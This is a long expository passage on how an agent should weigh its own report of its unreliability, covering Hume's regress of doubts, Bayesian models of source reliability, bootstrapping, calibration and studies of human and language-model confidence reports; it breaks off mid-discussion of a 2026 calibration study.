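In the running case, the agent is right 70 per cent of the time, so its confidence in "yes" should be 0.7. But its estimate of its reliability comes from the same faculty and has only a 0.7 chance of being right, so it seems that its confidence should fall to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. A third doubt would bring it down to 0.343, and the regress would continue towards zero.

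This can't be right, because a confidence of 0.49 in "yes" is a confidence of 0.51 in "no", and the third doubt raises "no" to 0.657. The more the agent doubted itself, the surer it would become of the answer it had rejected. Peijnenburg and Atkinson (2020) report in *The worst ever conceived by a man of genius* that David Owen made a similar objection to this reading of Hume, because it turns a sceptic into someone certain that the belief is false.

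Peijnenburg and Atkinson trace the mistake to a missing term. Several well-known readers of Hume, including C. S. Peirce and W. V. Quine, took him to be multiplying probabilities, and none of them noticed that this is the wrong calculation. Let A be the claim that the answer is right and B the claim that the estimate of reliability is right. Then:

P(A) = P(A | B)P(B) + P(A | ¬B)P(¬B)

Multiplying gives only the first term, the probability that the answer and the estimate are both right. The second term adds the probability that the answer is right even though the estimate is wrong.

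Suppose an agent estimates that its answer has a 0.7 probability of being right, and that this estimate itself has a 0.7 probability of being right. If the answer is no better than a guess when the estimate is wrong, the agent's confidence in its answer should be 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.64. Suppose also that the agent doubts each further estimate in the same way. The next doubt lowers the probability that the first estimate is right from 0.7 to 0.64, which lowers the agent's confidence in its answer to 0.628.

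| Number of doubts | Multiplying | Including the missing term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.343 | 0.628 |
| 4 | 0.240 | 0.6256 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.625 |

Peijnenburg and Atkinson say that in chains of doubt like this, the probability nearly always settles on a definite positive number. In one of their examples it falls from 0.9 to 5/6, and in another it rises to 3/5. The effect of each further doubt shrinks toward zero. Hume thought remote doubts lose their influence because the mind tires of them, but they have very little effect on the calculated probability anyway.

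The fall from 0.7 to 0.625 depends on the assumption that whenever the agent's estimate is wrong, its answers are worse than it thinks. Roush, Allen and Herbert (2012), in *Skepticism about Reasoning*, object that we cannot infer the direction of a mistake from the mere possibility of one. Suppose someone is 0.9 confident of a claim, then becomes only 80 per cent sure that she reasoned well. If she thinks her confidence should be 0.6 if she reasoned badly, it should now be 0.84. But suppose she began at 0.8, is 70 per cent sure that she reasoned well, and thinks that any mistake made her too cautious, so her confidence should then have been 0.95. In this case, her self-doubt should raise her confidence to about 0.85.

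Richard Price argued against Hume in the eighteenth century that a doubt about a doubt ought to restore the original belief, and John Vickers built a version of the regress in which every second doubt restores some of the confidence that the previous one removed. Roush and colleagues reply that neither pattern is inevitable. Belief could dwindle to nothing only if, at every stage, the agent had reason to think it had been overconfident by an amount that did not shrink, and only evidence about the agent could supply such reasons.

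An agent with no idea which way its estimate errs has no reason to lower its confidence. If its accuracy is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.8, its confidence should stay at 0.7. Repeated doubt about a range need not make the range uninformative either. Suppose an agent is 95 per cent sure that the objective probability of a claim lies between 0.8 and 0.85, then doubts those limits and widens the range, then doubts the new limits, and so on. If each widening is half the size of the one before, the limits can stay well short of 0 and 1 however many times the agent repeats this.

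Millican (2018), in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, notes that many recent defenders of Hume reject the standard complaint that repeated reflection need not lower the probability. Millican makes a more basic objection, that reason does not oblige us to keep reflecting. That seems correct for an agent that has already averaged over the ways its estimate might be wrong, because reminding itself that it is fallible gives it no new information.

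### Reliability as an unknown

An agent that says "I am unreliable" does provide new information, at least to a listener. Bayesian models of source reliability deal with this by treating the source's reliability as an unknown, about which each report is evidence. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed one of the best-known models in 2003. In its basic form, a source is either perfectly reliable or a randomiser, which affirms or denies a claim as if by tossing a coin. If the listener gives probability r to the source's being reliable and h to the claim's being true, then after the source affirms the claim:

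P(reliable | affirmed) = rh / [rh + (1 − r)/2]

Suppose r, the probability that the source is reliable, is 0.4. The source is then right 70 per cent of the time, because it is always right if reliable and right half the time if not. If the claim was as likely to be true as false, hearing it affirmed raises the listener's confidence in it to 0.7 and leaves r at 0.4. But if the claim began with a probability of only 0.1, its probability rises to just 0.21 and r falls to 0.12, because an implausible report is evidence that its source is unreliable.

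In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (2018), Collins, Hahn and colleagues study how people's trust in a source and their belief in what it says affect each other. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch tested how people revise their trust in several sources, some of which shared a background, and found support for Bovens and Hartmann's model.

These models usually assume that a claim's truth is independent of the source's reliability. This is reasonable when a witness talks about the weather, but not when the claim is "I am unreliable", which is true exactly when the source is unreliable. To weigh such a report, a listener needs to know how often reliable and unreliable sources would each make it. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a reliable source would never make it, so the listener could be certain that anyone who did was a randomiser, even though randomisers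 make the report only by chance. With less extreme types of source, the report is evidence of unreliability but doesn't prove it.

### An agent that describes itself

In this hypothetical example, an agent is equally likely to be good or poor. A good agent gets 10 per cent of its answers wrong, and a poor one gets 40 per cent wrong. When asked which it is, the agent answers with the same faculty and the same error rate as for any other question. The table shows what 200 such agents would say.

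| | Says "I am good" | Says "I am poor" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good agents | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Poor agents | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 130 | 70 | 200 |

Before the agent says anything about itself, a listener should trust its answer to an ordinary yes-or-no question to degree 0.75, the average of 0.9 and 0.6. If it says "I am poor", it is one of the 70 agents in the second column, 60 of which are poor, so the probability that it is poor rises from 0.5 to 60/70, or 0.857. If each of the 70 answered one ordinary question, the 10 good agents would get 9 right and the 60 poor agents would get 36 right, so trust in the agent's answer should fall to 45/70, or 0.643.

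If the agent says "I am good", the probability that it is good rises to 90/130, or 0.692, and trust in its answer rises to 0.808. The report "I am poor" is more likely to be true than "I am good", even though it comes from an agent that is probably poor, because good agents rarely make it, whereas poor agents quite often claim to be good.

The listener should expect the report to leave her trust unchanged on average. Trust falls to 0.643 in 35 per cent of cases and rises to 0.808 in the other 65 per cent, which averages to the 0.75 she began with. In this way too, evidence differs from Hume's endless doubts, each of which was bound to reduce belief.

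The agent in the running case states a number, so it needs a slightly larger example. Suppose that its error rate is equally likely to be 10, 30 or 50 per cent, and that it uses the same faculty to say which. When it gets this wrong, it is equally likely to name either of the other two rates. It will then say "30 in 100" with probability 0.05 if its true rate is 10 per cent, 0.7 if it is 30 per cent, and 0.25 if it is 50 per cent. These happen to add up to 1, so they are also the probabilities of the three rates once it has said so. Its expected error rate is:

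0.05 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.34

On these assumptions the listener should be 66 per cent confident in "yes", rather than 70, because agents that misstate their error rate are more often bad agents than good ones. Other assumptions would give a different correction.

### When the report is informative

In the example with two types, let g be the error rate of a good agent and b the error rate of a poor one. A poor agent says "I am poor" with probability 1 − b, because it is right, and a good agent says it with probability g, because it is wrong. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that the agent is poor are:

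odds after the report = odds before × (1 − b)/g

With g = 0.1 and b = 0.4, the report "I am poor" multiplies the odds that the agent is poor by 6, so even odds become 6 to 1. This report makes it more likely that the agent is poor if 1 − b is greater than g, that is, if g + b < 1. The report "I am good" multiplies the odds that the agent is good by (1 − g)/b, which is greater than 1 under the same condition.

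The condition holds whenever both error rates are below one half. It also holds when the good agent is reliable and the poor one merely guesses. If g is 0.1 and b is 0.5, hearing the agent say "I am poor" raises the probability that it is poor from 0.5 to 0.833. A guesser describes itself at random, but a listener can still learn from this report because a good agent would seldom make it.

The condition fails only if one type of agent is wrong more than half the time. If good agents are wrong 10 per cent of the time and poor agents 90 per cent, both types say "I am good" 90 per cent of the time, and a listener learns nothing from it. Puzzles about truth-tellers and liars rely on the extreme case, in which everyone claims to tell the truth. If the error rates are 20 and 90 per cent, good agents call themselves poor 20 per cent of the time and poor agents only 10 per cent, so "I am poor" has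 the opposite of its usual effect and doubles the odds that the agent is good.

### Habitual modesty and boasting

An agent's error rate on questions about itself may differ from its error rate on other questions, since some people are habitually modest and others boast. In general, the report "I am poor" is evidence that an agent is poor only if good agents say it less often than poor agents do, and the strength of that evidence depends on how much less often. The next table keeps the good and poor agents from the first example, who are right on 90 and 60 per cent of ordinary questions, but varies how they talk about themselves.

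| Habit | Good agents who say "I am poor" | Poor agents who say "I am poor" | Trust after "I am poor" | Trust after "I am good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 60% | 0.643 | 0.808 |
| Modest | 50% | 100% | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Boastful | 0% | 20% | 0.6 | 0.767 |
| Always modest | 100% | 100% | 0.75 | never said |
| Always boastful | 0% | 0% | never said | 0.75 |

Modesty makes an admission less informative and a favourable report more informative. If poor agents never call themselves good, an agent that does so must be good. Boasting has the reverse effect. If either habit leads all agents to give the same report, that report is no evidence of reliability, even when it is sincere and accurate. A poor agent that always says "I am poor" is telling the truth, but a listener who knows that good agents would say it too should leave her trust at 0.75.

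Often the listener doesn't know whether the agent has such a habit. Suppose the agent is equally likely to always say "I am poor" or to answer as in the first row. Good agents then say "I am poor" 55 per cent of the time and poor agents 80 per cent. Hearing this lowers trust in the agent's answer only slightly, from 0.75 to 0.722. It also raises the probability that the agent is habitually modest from 0.5 to 0.74, since the habit would explain the remark.

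### Errors that the answer and the report share

The calculations so far assume that once we know whether the agent is good or poor, a mistake about itself doesn't change the chance of a mistake about the ordinary question. This is doubtful when the same faculty produces both judgments. The agent may be muddled for a few minutes and get both wrong, much as two witnesses with the same background may make the same mistake.

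In one extreme case, the agent answers the ordinary question wrongly exactly when it describes itself wrongly. Of the 70 agents that say "I am poor", the 10 good ones are wrong about themselves and so give wrong ordinary answers, while the 60 poor ones are right about themselves and so give right ordinary answers. Trust in the answer should then rise from 0.75 to 0.857 when the agent says it is poor. At the opposite extreme, where the two mistakes never occur together, trust should fall to 0.429.

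Both extremes are artificial, but the agent's error rates are the same in each. So a listener can know how often an agent is wrong about the world and how often it is wrong about itself, and still not know how to use its report. She also needs to know how often it makes both mistakes together, which she is unlikely to learn from the agent's own testimony.

### Where the starting probabilities come from

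The example also assumes that good and poor agents are equally common. If the agent instead begins 95 per cent sure that it is good, its trust in its answers starts at 0.885. After it says "I am poor", it should put the chance that it is poor at only 24 per cent, and its trust should fall only to 0.828. Evidence about similar agents could justify starting at 95 per cent. But if that figure is just the agent's good opinion of itself, it comes from the faculty in doubt, and it weakens the admission before the agent has made it. The calculation is valid in both cases, so it can't show which one applies.

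A favourable report is more dangerous when the agent repeats it. Each "I am good" multiplies the odds that the agent is good by 2.25, so ten independent reports would raise the probability from 0.5 to more than 0.999. But an agent that has misjudged itself once will probably do so again for the same reason, and if it is only repeating itself, ten reports are worth no more than one. Erik Olsson's model of source reliability, which allows any degree of reliability from constant truth to constant falsehood, treats successive reports from one source as independent to keep the computation manageable. The model also increases trust in a source that says what the listener already believes, which would be bootstrapping if the agent were listening to itself.

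An agent can get better starting figures from outside information about itself or others like it. Without such information, it can only try several figures and see whether its conclusion holds across them.

### Why the calculation contains no loop

The table of 200 agents already allows for poor agents' mistakes about themselves. Forty of the 100 poor agents wrongly call themselves good, so only 60 are in the "I am poor" column. If we trusted an agent's admission less because the agent is probably poor, then concluded that it is less likely to be poor, and so on, we would be counting those mistakes twice.

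The table is a joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of the agent's quality and report before the agent speaks. When the agent says "I am poor", the listener discards the "I am good" column and works out the proportions in the remaining column. She does this only once, so the report is evidence of its own unreliability without cancelling itself. An argument graph could not represent this.

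A cruder rule for self-doubt leads to contradiction. Vickers suggested that, given that one's reason is weak, one's confidence in any claim should be lower than it was. Roush and colleagues apply this rule to the claim "my reason is weak". Given that my reason is weak, my confidence that it is weak must be 1, which can't be lower than it was before. They avoid the problem by asking how likely a particular claim is if one reasoned well about it and if one did not. They accept that one might still construct a sentence equivalent to a statement about its own reliability, which could cause trouble, but note that self-referring sentences cause trouble for other theories too. "I am poor" concerns the agent's general error rate, not the truth of that one remark, so it is not such a sentence.

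The calculation assumes that whoever performs it can reason about probabilities, which Hume's sceptic need not grant. Hume compares reason to a ruler whose enemy must borrow her authority to attack her, so that both weaken together until neither has any strength left. Restoring the missing term corrects the sceptic's arithmetic, but a person who doubts all her reasoning doubts the correction equally. *Scepticism with regard to Reason* notes that Thomas Reid criticized Hume's argument harshly but agreed that reason cannot be defended by reason.

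An agent weighing its own report also risks counting the same evidence twice. To a listener, "I am a poor reasoner" is new evidence, but the agent may have said it because it remembered making a lot of mistakes. In that case, it should update only on those memories. If it has no idea why it said so, it can treat the remark as a listener would. But the listener does the calculation with her own faculties, which the report doesn't discredit, while an agent whose report covers all its reasoning must rely on a faculty that may be wrong 40 times in 100.

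## Checking the report against an outside record

The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid remarked that it would be ridiculous to settle doubts about a man's honesty by asking him. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains, the man would call himself honest whether he was or not. Reid thought it just as absurd to use reasoning to prove that reasoning is trustworthy.

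The agent in the running case has made an admission against itself, and the example of good and poor agents showed why that is more credible than a boast. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, adds that a source's praise of itself can be less credible than its praise of others. He imagines an island where knights always answer correctly and fools answer at random. A visitor, Carol, thinks the islander she meets is equally likely to be either. If he says that another islander is a knight, she should be 75 per cent confident that he is right. If he says that he himself is a knight, she should be only 67 per cent confident, because the only mistake a fool can make about himself is to call himself a knight. The agent has also given a figure, 30 in 100, and someone has to compare it with a record of the agent's answers to find out whether it is accurate.

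### Relying on a source to test it

A track record can be circular too. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, imagines someone who tries to show that sense perception is reliable by listing a large sample of perceptual beliefs and finding that 97 per cent of them are true. One of the beliefs is that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. He has to look to check it, so he relies on sense perception again. Using a camera wouldn't avoid this, because somebody would have to look at the photographs.

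Alston calls this epistemic circularity. The premises are about goldfinches and trees, but nobody could accept them without already relying on perception. The argument is not logically circular, because its conclusion, that perception is reliable, is not one of its premises. Alston calls a source of belief basic if every otherwise good argument for its reliability uses premises drawn from that source. He finds it plausible that perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are all basic.

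He thinks such an argument can still justify its conclusion. Suppose a person is justified in believing there is a goldfinch simply because she seems to see one and has no strong reason to think otherwise. She doesn't first have to show that her sight is reliable, so she can use what she sees to argue that it is. The argument would not convince someone who doubted perception, who would reject its premises. But it could reassure someone who trusts her eyes in practice and wonders whether that trust is rational.

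### The fuel gauge

Jonathan Vogel's example of a fuel gauge shows why many philosophers find this too generous. Roxanne's gauge is reliable, but she has no reason to believe that it is or that it isn't. In the version given by Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, she reasons as follows:

1. She reads the gauge, which shows "full".
2. She believes that the tank is full.
3. She infers that the gauge was right on this occasion.
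4. She does the same on many other days, whatever the reading.
5. She concludes that the gauge is always right, and therefore reliable.

Roxanne has never checked the tank with a dipstick, and her conclusion is plainly unjustified, but it is harder to say which step is at fault. Barnett argues that anyone who accepts step 2 will struggle to reject the others. If Roxanne may believe that the gauge shows "full" and that the tank is full, she can hardly remain undecided about whether the gauge is right. And if she may believe that it was right ten days running, she has excellent evidence that it is reliable, because a gauge that picked one of five readings at random would be right ten times in a row only about once in 10 million attempts. Generalising from a sample is not the fault either. Titelbaum points out that if Roxanne knew the gauge was either always right or always wrong, she could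 reach her conclusion after a single reading.

Bootstrapping is one form of what Stewart Cohen calls the problem of easy knowledge. It arises for theories that allow basic knowledge, which Kallestrup, in *Bootstrap and rollback*, defines as knowledge that comes from a reliable process without prior knowledge that the process is reliable. Such theories explain how people can know things by sight without having studied how the eye works. But they also seem to let someone who sees a red wall infer, without checking the lighting, that it is not a white wall under a red light, even though such a wall would look the same to her.

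As Titelbaum reports, Cohen concluded that a theory permits bootstrapping whenever it lets a source justify beliefs before one has reason to think the source reliable. One could avoid this by always requiring such a reason, but that is the demand for earned trust discussed earlier, which might leave people with almost no beliefs. James Van Cleve has argued that any theory that rules out bootstrapping leads to scepticism.

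### What is wrong with bootstrapping

Titelbaum thinks the problem is that Roxanne could not have got an unfavourable result. He calls an investigation of a claim "no-lose" if the investigator begins without justification for the claim, knows that the investigation won't justify denying it, and knows that if the claim is true, the investigation will justify believing it. He thinks no correct theory of justification would allow no-lose investigations, apart from a few special cases involving things like memory loss.

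He gives the example of a king who has heard an unreliable rumour that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to spend the evening describing his conquests, truthfully if he has had any and inventing convincing ones if he hasn't. The stories turn out to be true, but the king has learned nothing from them, since he would have heard such stories either way.

Vogel doubted that this is a defect, because the process by which a person knows that she is conscious could never lead her to conclude that she isn't. Titelbaum replies that a conscious person who can know anything already has justification for believing that she is conscious, so she never meets the first condition.

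On Titelbaum's view, the agent in the running case could not withdraw its report merely because it had reviewed its 100 answers and stood by them all. The report differs from that review because an agent asked how reliable it is can give an unfavourable answer, as this one did. Keith DeRose used a similar point to defend Descartes, who relied on reason to show that reason is trustworthy. DeRose argued that because a faculty might discredit itself, learning that it doesn't has some value.

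Barnett replies that this gives no protection against a faculty that is systematically wrong. Suppose a source is equally likely to be always right, right half the time, or never right. If it says that it is always right, the probabilities of "always" and "never" both rise from about 33 to 40 per cent, because a source that is never right would also say that it is always right. The source's expected reliability stays at 50 per cent.

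A check can be capable of exposing errors and still be a poor one. Suppose an agent answers 100 yes-or-no questions twice. Wherever its two answers differ, one of them must be wrong. If the agent is wrong 30 per cent of the time and its mistakes in the two rounds are independent, it should expect about 42 disagreements (100 × 2 × 0.3 × 0.7). But if it makes the same mistakes again, there will be none, so agreement may show only that the agent is consistent. This also suggests how one might learn something from an untested witness. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* argues that it is dogmatic to believe a witness is reliable merely because he says so, but that one may judge his reliability by critically examining a rich body of his testimony.

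According to Michael Bergmann, whether a circular argument is malignant or benign depends on the state of mind of the person who uses it. Roughly, it is malignant if she doubts the source, or ought to, and benign otherwise. Roxanne ought to have an open mind about her gauge, so her argument is malignant. A person with no reason to distrust her memory may rely on it when she judges that it has served her well. Bondy argues that Bergmann's defence of benign circular arguments, like Alston's, faces important difficulties.

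On Bergmann's view, an agent that has just reported its own unreliability can no longer use its answers as evidence of their own reliability, even if it could have done so the day before. This seems right, but it also seems to favor agents that never examine themselves. The words "or ought to" reduce this problem, since an agent that has seen many signs of its mistakes ought to have doubts even if it has none. But even a benign circle produces no new evidence, because an agent without doubts would find no errors when it reviewed its own answers, just as the doubting agent would. Bergmann permits the agent without doubts to keep trusting itself, but this doesn't mean that it has passed a test of its reliability.

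Barnett thinks that the circle is harmless in itself and that Roxanne goes wrong at step 2, when she believes a gauge she has no reason to trust. He holds that, without other evidence, one's confidence in a source's report should equal the source's expected reliability. In one of his examples, Charles knows that his barometer is right either 95 per cent of the time or always, and considers these equally likely, so he should be 97.5 per cent confident in each reading. Instead, he becomes certain of every reading, and after 100 days he concludes that the barometer is perfect. He reaches this conclusion only because he trusted each reading more than he should have.

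This account is the most useful for the running case because it gives the agent a figure. If the agent accepts its own report, it should be 70 per cent confident in each answer it reviews. It will then expect 70 of the 100 to be right, as it did before the review. Barnett suspects that people are entitled to trust their own memory and reasoning without first having reason to think them reliable, even though they aren't entitled to trust a gauge in this way. The agent can't rely fully on this exception, because its report has given it a reason for doubt.

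### What makes a record independent

Titelbaum complains that philosophers often ask for an "independent" check without explaining what they mean. For the agent in the running case, the main requirement is that someone grade its answers against facts it did not supply. If it says Lima is further east than Miami, the grader should check an atlas rather than rely on the agent's memory of one. The agent must also commit to each answer before it learns the correct one.

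The log of answers shouldn't depend on the agent's memory either. Suppose the agent has got 30 of 100 answers wrong but forgets half of its mistakes. It will remember 15 errors in 85 answers and put its error rate at about 18 per cent. That figure is much too low, even if every remembered answer was graded correctly against an atlas. A log made at the time avoids this if it includes every answer. Similarly, somebody else should choose the questions, because the agent could keep to easy ones.

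Someone still has to read the log and the atlas, just as someone had to look at Alston's photographs. This isn't a problem if the doubt concerns only geography, because someone who is bad at geography can still compare two words on a page. But a record that is independent of one doubt may not be independent of a wider one.

Suppose the agent's report covers all its judgements, including its marking, so that it also mismarks 30 in 100 answers. If it has made 30 errors in 100 answers, it will on average catch 21 of them and mark 21 of its 70 correct answers as wrong, so it will count 42 errors. It would count 30 if it had made no errors, and 50 if it had made 50. The count still rises with the true number of errors, though less steeply, so an agent that knew how often it mismarked could correct for this. But these figures assume that its mistakes in marking are independent of its mistakes in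 answering. If it misreads the atlas whenever the atlas contradicts its answer, it will find no errors, and it will be bootstrapping again. An outsider can avoid this problem by marking the answers herself.

### How much a record settles

Suppose an independent marker finds 30 errors in 100 answers. The agent's underlying error rate need not be exactly 30 per cent, because an agent with a somewhat higher or lower rate could easily have produced the same result. A 95 per cent confidence interval gives the range of rates that fit the record reasonably well. In one standard version, it contains every rate p that satisfies:

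|0.3 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/100]

The square root is the typical distance between the rate in a sample of 100 and the true rate p. If the marker used this method on many samples, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true rate. Here the interval runs from about 22 to 40 per cent. The next table shows how the interval changes with the length of the record.

| Errors found | 95 per cent interval for the error rate |
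|---|---|
| 3 in 10 | 11 to 60 per cent |
| 30 in 100 | 22 to 40 per cent |
| 120 in 400 | 26 to 35 per cent |
| 300 in 1,000 | 27 to 33 per cent |

Ten answers can't show that the agent does better than guessing. A hundred can, but they can't confirm its figure of 30 per cent very precisely. If the marker had found 36 errors, the interval would have run from 27 to 46 per cent, and the agent's report could still have been exactly right. If she had found 45, it would have run from 36 to 55 per cent, and she would have had good reason to think the agent had understated its errors. To halve the interval, she needs about four times as many answers.

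A wide interval doesn't in itself require the agent to be less confident. If the agent began by treating every error rate as equally likely, then after 30 errors in 100 answers it should expect an error rate of 31/102, or 30.4 per cent, and be 69.6 per cent confident in its next answer. After three errors in 10, it should expect an error rate of 33 per cent and be 67 per cent confident, because the shorter record leaves it closer to the 50 per cent it started with.

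The intervals in the table assume that the errors are independent. If the 100 questions came in 20 groups of five, and the agent got each group either all right or all wrong, the record would be only as informative as 20 independent answers. The interval would run from about 15 to 52 per cent.

### Choosing which answers to count

Even a long and accurate record doesn't determine the error rate for the next answer, because that answer belongs to many classes. Alston notes that a belief that there is a tree nearby is a belief about a tree, about something close up, and about the physical surroundings, and that people may not be equally reliable about all three. The class one chooses for estimating the error rate is called the reference class.

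Suppose the agent answered 50 geography questions with 5 errors and 50 history questions with 25. Its overall error rate is 30 per cent, but its rate is 10 per cent in geography and 50 per cent in history. If the next question is about history, the agent should be about 50 per cent confident, which is no better than a guess. A narrower class, however, has a shorter record. The interval for history runs from 37 to 63 per cent, and if the agent narrowed the class to questions about one battle, it might have only one case to go on. There is also no obvious place to stop narrowing, since the agent's reliability may depend on other things too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Self-Doubt* point out that it can vary with the method used and between "yes" and "no" answers.

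The agent has an incentive to choose whichever class of questions makes it look best. After getting a history question wrong, it might decide that the question was really about dates, and that it is usually good at dates. It is safer to define the classes before marking the answers, and to divide them only where there is some reason to expect a difference in reliability.

The agent may also have changed since it gave the answers. Alston defines reliability as a tendency to produce true beliefs in the situations one normally meets, and he treats a track record as strong evidence of this tendency only if it comes from normal conditions. A doctor's record from when she was rested may be a poor guide to her diagnoses after 36 hours awake. Some changes are gradual. Suppose the agent made 10 errors in its first 50 answers and 20 in its last 50. If its error rate had stayed the same, a gap that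 large would arise by chance only a few times in 100. The agent should therefore give more weight to the later answers and be closer to 60 than 70 per cent confident in the next one, even though this again means relying on fewer cases.

### Dawid's result

A forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, 70 per cent of the things it forecasts with 70 per cent confidence happen, and likewise for every other level of confidence. Someone who gave the yearly frequency of rain as the chance of rain every day would be well calibrated without knowing anything in particular about tomorrow. Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that a coherent forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it follows that such a forecaster can't coherently revise its forecasts to correct their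 calibration, however strongly a finite record suggests that they are badly calibrated.

Suppose an agent is 90 per cent sure of each of its answers, and would be 90 per cent sure of the next one regardless of how it did on earlier ones. It then learns that it got 30 of 100 wrong. Given its own credences, the chance of at least that many errors was about 1 in 40 million. To remain coherent, it must still attribute the errors to bad luck and be 90 per cent sure of its next answer.

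This agent had in effect decided in advance to ignore its record. An agent that began with some doubt about its accuracy would have become less confident as the errors came in, and could have done so coherently. The forecasts it expected to be well calibrated would already have taken the record into account. So Dawid's result allows a coherent agent to learn from a record, but only in ways that its earlier probabilities provided for. If those probabilities overstated its reliability, it may learn too little from its errors.

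Roush's reply relies on her distinction between an agent's confidence and the objective probability that it is right when it has that confidence. The agent can treat the record as evidence about this objective probability, and then change its confidence to match. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the rule for revision as:

Pₙ₊₁(q) = Pₙ(q | Pₙ(q) = x and PR(q | Pₙ(q) = x) = y) = y

Here Pₙ is the agent's confidence before taking account of the record, Pₙ₊₁ is its confidence afterwards, and PR is the objective probability. According to the entry, nobody could collect enough evidence in a lifetime to be certain of the value of y, but the agent can average over the possible values. If it is 90 per cent sure of "yes", and gives a probability of 0.8 to the record's figure of 0.7 being correct and 0.2 to its original 0.9 being correct, its new confidence should be 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 ×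 0.9, or 74 per cent.

Dawid's theorem still holds, and an agent certain that its confidence always matched the objective probability would have nothing to revise. Roush's rule can help only an agent that allows for a difference between the two. An agent that is 90 per cent sure of its answers but reports that 30 in 100 of them are wrong has already admitted such a difference.

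## What people and language models can report about their own errors

An agent can calculate its error rate if it has a record of its answers marked right or wrong. The agent in the running case offers only a statement that about 30 in 100 of its answers are wrong. A listener can learn from this statement only if agents with different error rates tend to say different things. Whether they do depends on how they arrive at their figures.

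### Where the figure could come from

The agent might have estimated its error rate from something it observed in itself while answering, such as how often it felt doubt. It might have inferred the rate from its behaviour, as an observer could, after seeing itself hesitate or change its answers. Or it might remember that someone once marked 100 of its answers and found 30 errors.

Philosophers disagree about whether inner observation happens. David Armstrong and William Lycan thought that people have an inner sense that detects their mental states much as sight detects objects. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) collects the usual objections to this view. Introspection has no organ apart from the brain itself, as Sydney Shoemaker pointed out. A mental state, unlike a tree, may depend partly on the observer's awareness of it. And nobody can check a person's report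 of an inner state against information from outside that person's head.

Gareth Evans argued instead that people work out whether they believe there will be a third world war by thinking about the world, not about their own minds. An agent can find out what it believes in this way, but it can't find out that it is wrong. If it checks its answer about Lima and Miami by thinking about the cities again, it will be relying on the reasoning it meant to test and will usually get the same answer.

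Peter Carruthers holds that people work out their own states of mind by interpretation, in roughly the way they work out other people's, though they have more evidence about themselves. On this view, much of what feels like inner observation is inference.

All these accounts concern mental states such as beliefs and feelings, whereas an error is a mismatch between a belief and the world, so even a perfect inner sense could not detect one directly. At best, the agent could detect something that tends to accompany its errors, such as hesitation. Someone would then need graded answers to find out how often the hesitant ones are wrong. The agent itself need not have seen the grades, because learning or training may have made it hesitate more when it is wrong, without it remembering how that happened.

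Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that people are good even at the easier task of describing their present experience. One of his examples in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008) is that many people say they see a wide scene clearly, then concede on reflection that only a small area around where they are looking is clear. If people can be wrong about an experience while they are having it, a feeling of confidence deserves some suspicion too.

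### Witnesses, students and shoppers

Some of the best evidence that people can judge their own accuracy comes from police line-ups. John Wixted and Gary Wells reviewed experiments on this in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* (2017). When the line-up was fair and witnesses stated their confidence immediately, those who identified a suspect with high confidence were right about 97 per cent of the time. Less confident witnesses were right less often, so a listener who knew nothing else about the witnesses could have learned a lot by asking how sure they were.

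Feedback can alter that confidence, however. In a 1998 experiment, Wells and Amy Bradfield showed people a security video of a gunman and then a set of photographs that did not include him. All 352 witnesses picked someone, so all were wrong. The experimenters then told some that they had identified the suspect, others that the suspect was someone else, and the rest nothing. Witnesses who were told they were right remembered having been more certain when they chose and having had a better view. The effect was weaker among those who had stated their confidence before hearing the feedback. Confidence recorded at the time is therefore better evidence than a later memory of it.

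People do worse when they describe their general tendencies. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross (2002) asked students to compare themselves with their fellow students on various traits. They then told the students that most people rate themselves above average on such traits, and asked whether this tendency had affected their own ratings. Of those who had rated themselves above average, 63 per cent said their ratings were accurate, another 13 per cent said they had been too modest, and only about a quarter admitted any bias in their own favour.

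In 2012, Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich found that people without this blind spot were no better at avoiding the classic biases. Their admissions of bias were probably true, since almost everyone has these biases, but gave little information about who had them most. If the people who admitted to bias had been the more biased ones, the blind spot would do little harm, because a listener could still use the differences between people's reports.

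People also misreport why they reached a judgement. In a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. Twelve per cent chose the pair on the far left and 40 per cent chose the pair on the far right. When the researchers asked whether position had influenced the choice, virtually everyone denied it. The shoppers said they had chosen on quality, which is a plausible theory of how people choose stockings but was false here.

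The eyewitness reports her confidence in one judgement right after making it, while the students report on a whole class of judgements. The agent's statement in the running case is like the students'. The agent would probably estimate its errors more accurately by noting its confidence in each of its 100 answers as it gives them, then adding up the expected errors, than by judging its overall reliability directly.

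### Asking a language model how sure it is

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. If asked how sure it is of an answer, it will give a number, but that number might only imitate how people talk about confidence. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues had models estimate the probability that their own proposed answers were true. These estimates were fairly well calibrated, and the models could also predict to some extent which questions they would get right.

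Recent results on simple factual questions are more impressive. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, 100 trivia questions and excluded one because its answer was disputed. They used AUROC, a standard score, to measure how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

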